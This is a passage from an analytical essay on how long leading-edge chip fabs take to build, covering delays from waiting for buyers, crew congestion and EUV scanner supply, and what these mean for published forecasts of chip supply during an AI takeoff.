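Suppliers can also stay cautious during the boom. At the forum where Hou spoke, the chairman of Foxconn, which assembles servers and phones, said that companies throughout the supply chain were under great pressure to expand and could not help worrying whether they would earn the money back, 财联社 reports. A supplier that doubts the boom will last may raise prices and make customers wait longer instead of building a new factory.

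Chipmakers could reduce this fear by paying in advance or guaranteeing a minimum order, as their own customers sometimes do for them. TSMC says it works closely with toolmakers well ahead of time, but a wrong forecast costs it nothing. A firm order would cost it more, but TSMC has the cash to place one.

The same reasoning applies to construction workers. Contractors let crews go when projects stop, as the reported departures from Samsung's Taylor site show, and a skilled pipefitter who finds steady work elsewhere may not come back. The shortage of workers that Hou describes is a technical limit on TSMC in 2026, but part of it probably also comes from the fabs that companies did not build in 2023 and 2024. Even if they had built them, training enough people for four times as many projects would have been hard.

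A database that recorded the cause of every delay would therefore list shortages of tools and labour for most of those in 2026. Each entry would be correct for its fab, but the database would not show that some of those shortages began with weak demand. A long period of reliable demand would reduce them, but only after suppliers had built their own factories and trained their own staff.

### Congestion

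When many companies build at once, they compete for the same crews and tools, so each project can take longer than it would have alone. Suppose a region has enough skilled crews to build ten fabs at full speed, and each fab takes 24 months with a full crew. If companies start more than ten, they share the crews evenly. Again, the figures are illustrative:

| Fabs started together | Time to build each | Fabs finished per year, on average |
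|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24 months | 2.5 |
| 10 | 24 months | 5 |
| 15 | 36 months | 5 |
| 20 | 48 months | 5 |

A region can raise its construction output by building up to ten fabs at once without delaying any of them. Beyond ten, each additional fab delays all the others, and the region's total construction output doesn't increase.

Congestion, like pacing, makes recorded building times longer. A fab might take 48 months because it shares crews with other projects during a boom, or because its owner spent two years waiting for buyers. In neither case does the figure measure how quickly a company could build a single fab if it had everything it needed. The best estimates of that probably come from fabs whose owners wanted them soon but faced less competition from other projects, such as P3, which Samsung began in 2020.

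Estimates of how fast total chip capacity can grow should treat waiting for buyers and congestion differently. When buyers arrive, the waiting ends but congestion gets worse, because every company wants crews and tools at the same time. An analyst who subtracts the waits for buyers from past construction times, then assumes that 20 companies could all build at the resulting speed, would be far too optimistic.

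It is hard to tell how much congestion has slowed fabs so far. TSMC's four 3-nanometre fabs are on schedule or slightly ahead, but other companies' fabs may not be. TSMC buys more tools than any other foundry, so suppliers have good reason to serve it first, and the delays may fall on smaller companies. On the July call, an analyst raised the opposite worry, that competitors might reserve enough of ASML's new capacity to slow TSMC down.

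A company can also avoid congestion by not starting a fab it cannot staff. Its projects then finish on time, and the shortage of workers shows up only as unmet demand. This may be happening at TSMC, where Hou describes too few workers and too few fabs, but the published dates have not changed. Most of the plants TSMC has started in the rush of 2026 are not due until 2028 or later, so any delays have yet to appear.

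Builders and toolmakers can expand, so congestion does not have to last. In the example, the region would need 20 crews to build 20 fabs in 24 months each. If the number of crews grew by a quarter every year, it would double in about three years, which is as long as it takes to build a fab. Higher pay would attract some workers sooner, though partly from other fabs. Companies can also move people between countries, as TSMC did when it sent technicians to Arizona, but that helps less when it is building 13 plants at home.

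## What this means for chip supply in an AI takeoff

Forecasters have mostly used factories built in ordinary times to estimate how fast chipmakers could meet demand in a takeoff. If some of those factories took longer to build because chipmakers were waiting for buyers, a chip shortage may hold back a takeoff for less time than the forecasts imply.

### Lead times in AI forecasts

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) argued in detail in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* that physical production would limit AI. They defined transformative AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They listed ten things that had to happen by 2043, estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied these probabilities to get 0.4 per cent. They gave a 46 per cent probability to one of the ten, a huge increase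 in chip and electricity production.

"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" gives equal weight to seven cases for the number of chips AGI would need, because that number is unknown. The cases range from fewer than 100,000 wafers to more than a billion. The paper estimates that the world would almost certainly make enough chips in the smallest case, with a 50 per cent chance for 10 million wafers and a 2 per cent chance in the largest case. The average is 51 per cent for chips alone, and the need for power plants lowers it to 46 per cent.

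The odds fall so fast because of lead times. A company can rent ten AI processors in seconds, but an order for ten million would require new fabs, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said take three to five years. An order a hundred times larger would also require more engineers, toolmakers and power plants. They called the chip shortage of 2020 to 2023 the "clearest proof". Carmakers lost an estimated $210 billion of revenue in 2021 because they could not get chips, and the industry still needed about three years to catch up.

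The shortage is weaker evidence than it seems, because chipmakers' reluctance to build probably accounts for some of the three years. The carmakers bore those losses, while a chipmaker that built a fab for them would have earned only the price of the chips. Carmakers had also cancelled orders in 2020, so a chipmaker had good reason to wonder whether they would still be buying when the fab opened.

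The estimate of three to five years still seems sound, although the evidence for it has held up less well. In 2026, when buyers were queuing for chips, C.C. Wei of TSMC gave an estimate that comes to the same range once the production ramp is included.

In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI processors, used about 0.5 per cent of the world's leading-edge wafers, and they called it aggressive to assume that its data-centre sales would keep growing by 50 per cent a year. By 2025, AI processors accounted for a high-teens percentage of TSMC's revenue, according to TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also cited TSMC's plan to invest $100 billion over three years, and the company is investing $60–64 billion in 2026 alone. AI software has advanced at least as fast. *AGI Will Set Off an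 Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) points out that AI has produced original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics and that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. The 60 per cent chance that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave to the necessary algorithms being invented now looks low, so more depends on the hardware.

Later forecasters have treated construction time in very different ways. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from the research group Epoch AI, allows four to five years for a new leading-edge fab and about two for a major upgrade of an existing one. The upgrade estimate includes 12 to 18 months for tool delivery, plus time for installation and ramp-up. The estimate for a new fab is based on the roughly three years of construction expected at TSMC's Arizona site and the average of two and a half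 years for American fabs in the 2010s, with time added for permits and preparation. Epoch AI concludes that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year of waiting. A trillion-dollar cluster expected around 2030 on the current trend would then arrive around 2035.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025), part of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario, assumed that the capacity of TSMC's most advanced lines would grow by about 15 per cent a year, and used no lead time for fabs. On that assumption, AI chip production could still grow by 65 per cent a year through 2027, because AI used so few of the available wafers. Growth would then slow to about 25 per cent a year.

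Binder's forecast is much faster. It uses US government tables of what each industry buys from the others to calculate how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work, and finds that output would double in well under two years even with construction delays. The fuller account, *The AI industrial explosion, part 1*, assumes that robot crews working around the clock could build factories in three to six months. Its benchmark is Tesla's car plant in Shanghai, which took 168 days. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) starts from the same plant but allows six to nine months for a robot factory in China when demand is massive and funding is not a constraint. It allows two years or more in most Western countries.

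| Forecast | Time allowed for new capacity | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 3–5 years for a fab | Their own estimate, supported by the 2020–23 shortage |
| Epoch AI | 4–5 years for a new fab, 2 for an upgrade | Construction records, permit times, tool deliveries |
| Dean | None, but capacity grows 15% a year | Recent growth of TSMC's capacity |
| Binder | 3–6 months for a factory | A fast car plant, with robot crews |
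| Denain and Rivière | 6–9 months in China, 2 years or more in the West, for a robot factory | Fast car plants |

Binder, Denain and Rivière look at how fast an owner in a hurry builds, which is the right kind of evidence for a takeoff, but their evidence comes from car plants. Epoch AI uses data from chip factories, which are more relevant, but includes years when some owners were in no hurry.

### Do past building times overstate the limit?

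The argument that they do has five premises:

1. Some fabs opened late because their owners were waiting for buyers.
2. Construction records count that waiting as building time.
3. Forecasters base their estimates on those records.
4. Owners would not wait for buyers in a takeoff.
5. Nothing else would slow construction enough to cancel the gain.

If all five are true, new fabs would arrive sooner in a takeoff than forecasters expect.

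Owners almost certainly delay some plants until demand improves. Samsung, SK Hynix and Intel all stopped work on large plants when the market was weak, and SK Hynix's M15X plant shows that work could resume quickly.

The records include time spent waiting for demand only if it came after groundbreaking. The average build time across several hundred fabs is also no longer than Wei's estimate for a boom, so such waiting cannot have inflated the average much.

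A single paused fab distorts an average more when the sample is small. The two and a half years that Epoch AI uses for American fabs match VerWey's average of 918 days for the 2010s. Suppose, as an illustration, that such an average covered 20 fabs and that one of them was Intel's Fab 42, which was paused and took about 3,300 days. Without Fab 42, the average would be about 790 days, or four months shorter.

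Even saving four months would hardly change Epoch AI's forecast, since that is less than a tenth of four to five years. Much of the remaining time goes to permits and preparation, which would be needed even if buyers were eager.

The argument applies more to Dean's 15 per cent growth rate, although that is not a lead time. Dean cites reports that TSMC's advanced lines were sometimes running at as little as 70 per cent of capacity, and a company with that much idle equipment has no reason to expand quickly. The growth rate therefore partly reflects weak demand. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a later projection of the world's AI computing power, draws heavily on Dean's work, so an assumption of this kind can stay in use after the market has changed.

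Dean also thought wafers were very unlikely to limit AI chips before 2028. That was wrong by January 2026, when cloud companies told Wei that silicon from TSMC was their bottleneck. Dean expected advanced packaging to be the tighter limit, which was at least partly right, since Wei said in July that a packaging shortage was holding back customers' growth.

The historical evidence therefore gives the argument sound but modest support. Waiting for buyers has made some fabs very late and added a little to the average delay. It has probably had a larger effect on how many fabs companies started.

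### How much a shorter lead time would help

A simple growth model shows what is at stake. Suppose that chipmakers each year start new capacity equal to everything that already exists, and that it arrives *L* years later. The capacity arriving now is then as large as the whole industry was *L* years ago. If the industry grows at a steady rate *g*, it was smaller then by a factor of exp(−*gL*), so

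*g = exp(−gL)*

In the sample of five fabs, the illustrative average lead time is 51.6 months (4.3 years) with the waiting included and 34 months (2.83 years) after correcting for it.

| Lead time | Growth rate *g* | Doubling time once growth is steady | Time to the first doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 years | 0.29 | 2.4 years | 5.3 years |
| 2.83 years | 0.36 | 1.9 years | 3.8 years |

In this model, cutting the lead time by a third shortens the steady doubling time by only a fifth. A larger *g* means the industry was smaller when it placed the orders now arriving, which partly offsets the gain from the shorter lead time.

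The last column assumes that no fabs are under construction when the takeoff begins. In that case, no new capacity arrives for *L* years, and total capacity then takes another year to double. The shorter lead time brings this first doubling forward by almost 18 months. If a takeoff lasts a few years, the earlier doubling matters much more than the later growth rate.

Binder's more elaborate model, in *The AI industrial explosion, part 2*, behaves the same way. When half of all output is reinvested, raising the construction lag from zero to one year adds 3.2 years to the first doubling of energy production but only about 0.7 years to the second.

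Chipmakers have never come close to starting a whole new industry every year. If they start less, the lead time matters less:

| New capacity started each year, as a share of existing capacity | Doubling time with a 4.3-year lead time | Doubling time with a 2.83-year lead time | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.4 years | 1.9 years | 20% |
| 50% | 3.4 years | 2.8 years | 17% |
| 20% | 5.8 years | 5.1 years | 12% |

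With the longer lead time, going from 50 to 100 per cent shortens the doubling time by a year. That is twice the reduction from cutting the lead time by a third in the top row. Misjudging the number of new fabs will cause a larger forecasting error than misjudging the building time.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of making 20 million wafers a year for AI, ten times the world's leading-edge output in 2022, at one in ten. To grow tenfold in 15 years, chipmakers would have to start work each year on new capacity equal to about 30 per cent of what exists with the longer lead time, or 24 per cent with the shorter. TSMC's usual growth of 5 to 9 per cent implies starting roughly 6 to 11 per cent, and the company now has about four times as many projects under way as it used to. Some of those are little more than plans, and AI would not get every wafer, but if demand for chips lasts, one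 in ten looks too low.

Lead time becomes decisive when growth is much faster. A commenter on Binder's first part suggested that leading-edge chips might be the main obstacle to doubling the economy's physical capital every year. Binder replied that chip production is a small part of that capital and that an economy can make up for long lead times by building more at once, but admitted not having studied the bottleneck in detail. In the growth model, doubling capacity every year means starting about five times the existing capacity each year if the lead time is 2.83 years, and about 14 times if it is 4.3 years. An automated economy might be able to afford to build at the lower rate, but it is hard to see where the tools would come from at either rate.

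### Congestion, tools and empty shells

The strongest reason to doubt that building times would fall in a takeoff is that every chipmaker would be building at once. In the earlier illustration, a region had enough crews for ten fabs, and starting 15 made each take 50% longer. The same increase would turn 34 months into 51 and cancel all the time saved by not waiting for buyers. Until builders had trained more crews, a lead-time estimate inflated by past pauses for weak demand could be about right by coincidence.

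The supply of chipmaking tools may limit growth in chip capacity more than the supply of construction crews does. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dylan Patel*, an interview with a chip-industry analyst, includes a section on why the scanner maker ASML will be the main constraint on AI computing power by 2030. A rough calculation supports this. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders counted about 150 EUV scanners in the world in late 2022. If ASML sold about 50 a year after that, there were some 300 by the end of 2025, and selling another 48, as it did in 2025, would add about 16 per cent. If chipmakers can start only that much new capacity each year, capacity would double every 6.7 years with the longer lead time and every 6.0 years with the shorter.

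ASML's output also reflects past caution, as the last downturn showed, and it too would expand if it were sure of its customers, so 16 per cent is not necessarily permanent. But ASML's latest expansion is planned for 2028, and its suppliers would have to grow as well. If demand were certain, the waiting at fabs would therefore end almost at once, but the shortage of tools would ease only some years later.

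Empty factory shells could help in the meantime, but companies can fill each one only once. By late 2026 chipmakers were already filling most of the shells left over from the last slump, so fewer would be available for a takeoff in the next year or two than for one in 2024.

The same is true of wafers that now go into phones and laptops. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated in 2023 that Nvidia's production could in theory grow a hundredfold if it took over the leading-edge capacity that others were using. AI chips have since taken up a good part of that capacity, so their supply will depend more on new fabs.

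### Demand that chipmakers may still doubt

The argument also assumes that chipmakers would know they were in a takeoff. In January 2026, when an analyst asked about fears of an AI bubble, Wei said, "I'm also very nervous about it", and added that investing $52–56 billion carelessly would be a disaster for TSMC. Wei had spent three or four months questioning customers and the cloud companies that buy from them. The cloud companies showed evidence that AI was helping their businesses, and Wei checked their finances and found the companies "very rich". That was enough to justify the investment, though Wei said "I do not know" when asked whether the good years would last.

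Six months later, demand was even stronger, and TSMC announced another $100 billion for Arizona. When an analyst asked for the timetable, Wei said it "will depend on the market situation". He expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but was not sure whether it would dip before then.

These remarks come from the chipmaker with the most customers, during the worst shortage in years, so a takeoff is unlikely to remove doubt about demand right away. Epoch AI argues that this doubt will lead investors to expand in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and check the returns before going further. Such caution delays the start of fab construction but doesn't slow the work once it begins. In the model, the shorter lead time brings the first doubling 18 months sooner, and a year of hesitation would cancel most of that gain.

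On the other hand, TSMC raised its budget twice in 2026 even though its chief executive was openly unsure how long the boom would last. The tool-ordering rule worked out earlier also implies that a chipmaker with good margins should order even when the chance of having customers is well below 100%. A takeoff that was merely likely could be enough to get many fabs started, though probably not enough to make chipmakers start a whole new industry's worth of fabs every year.

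Customers could take over some of the risk by paying in advance, and they can afford to. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* calculates that Nvidia's 2025 earnings alone could cover all of TSMC's investment for the previous three years. A promise to pay for fabs that end up idle would be worth more to TSMC than a loan, because TSMC is not short of money. According to *Silicon ceiling*, its investment has fallen from about half of its sales in 2022 to a third in 2026, so it could spend much more. If a customer covered the whole cost of idle tools, TSMC would lose nothing by ordering them early.

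With such a promise, the customer has to be confident that the demand will come, instead of the chipmaker. That could still be an improvement, because an AI company whose systems were speeding up its own research would see a takeoff beginning before a chipmaker did, and a binding order would be better evidence of demand than a forecast.

A government could give the same guarantee on a larger scale. Denain and Rivière studied sudden surges in demand for fighter planes, tanks, artillery shells and other goods, and found that annual growth multiples rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. Wartime production also collapsed as soon as the demand went away, which is what chipmakers fear, so a useful guarantee would have to cover the years after the emergency. Even with a guarantee, fabs would still be slow to build. The American government turned car plants into weapons plants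 during the Second World War, but nobody can turn a car plant into a leading-edge fab. Synthetic rubber is a closer comparison because the United States had to build that industry from almost nothing, which took four years even with government money and wartime urgency.

AI companies could also build their own fabs. *Silicon ceiling* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI has urged TSMC to "just build more capacity", and Elon Musk plans to build Terafab. A company that wants the chips for itself does not have to wait for anyone else to commit, but it has to master a manufacturing process, which Samsung and Intel have struggled to do despite decades of experience. Wei told investors that changing foundries is "not buying milk from 7-Eleven" and takes about five years. Wei has an interest in saying so, but a newcomer would still probably replace a demand-driven delay with a technical one. It would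 also compete with TSMC for crews and scanners.

### What only faster building can shorten

Even if every chipmaker were sure of its buyers, a fab would still take time to build, equip and ramp. Different things would shorten each part of the wait:

| Part of the lead time | Would certain demand shorten it? | What else could |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for buyers | Yes, almost entirely | Guarantees, advance payment |
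| Permits | No | Faster decisions by governments |
| Waiting for crews and tools | Not at first, and it may get longer | More trained workers, more toolmaking capacity |
| Building the shell and cleanroom | Slightly, through overtime and larger crews | Robots, better planning |
| Installing and testing tools | Slightly | Robots, more experienced installers |
| Ramp | Slightly | Faster analysis of defects, better simulation |

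The last three rows are the part that only faster construction or automation could shorten much. They correspond to Wei's three to five years.

*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, a post by an engineer at a Samsung fab in the United States, describes this work in detail. The engineer imagines AI that can do all office work at ten times human speed. It could design the fab, plan the construction, train technicians and find the causes of defects much faster. But concrete often needs about a month to reach full strength, and a lithography scanner takes four to five months to assemble, or seven to nine including set-up in the fab. Builders and toolmakers can do much of this work in parallel, so the total is less than the sum of these times.

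The ramp is harder to shorten. A wafer can take months to go through the thousands of steps in a leading-edge process, and a change at one step may cause a defect hundreds of steps later. The engineer says the repeated trial runs for a new leading-edge process have historically taken one to two years. AI could shorten the time between runs and perhaps reduce their number, but it could not shorten the run itself. A company copying a working fab has less to learn, so the ramp should limit expansion of an existing process less than the introduction of a new one.

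The engineer guesses that such AI, even with humanoid robots, would raise the growth of advanced chip capacity only from 14 per cent a year to between 16.8 and 18.2 per cent over the next two or three years. The engineer's list of physical limits is more convincing than this estimate. The 14 per cent is an industry projection of what chipmakers will build, so it already includes their caution about demand. The estimate allows for faster work at each fab but not for companies starting many more fabs. Those extra fabs would make little difference over two or three years, because few would be finished, but they could make a very large difference over ten.

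Binder's estimate of three to six months for a factory is probably too optimistic for a fab, at least early on, because a fab, unlike a car plant, needs a leading-edge cleanroom and EUV scanners. Even if automation only halved the corrected lead time, from 34 months to 17, the first doubling in the growth model would come after 2.4 years instead of 3.8. That is nearly as large a gain as removing all the waiting for buyers. But the first robots would have to work in fabs designed for human crews and install tools that had been built at the old speed.
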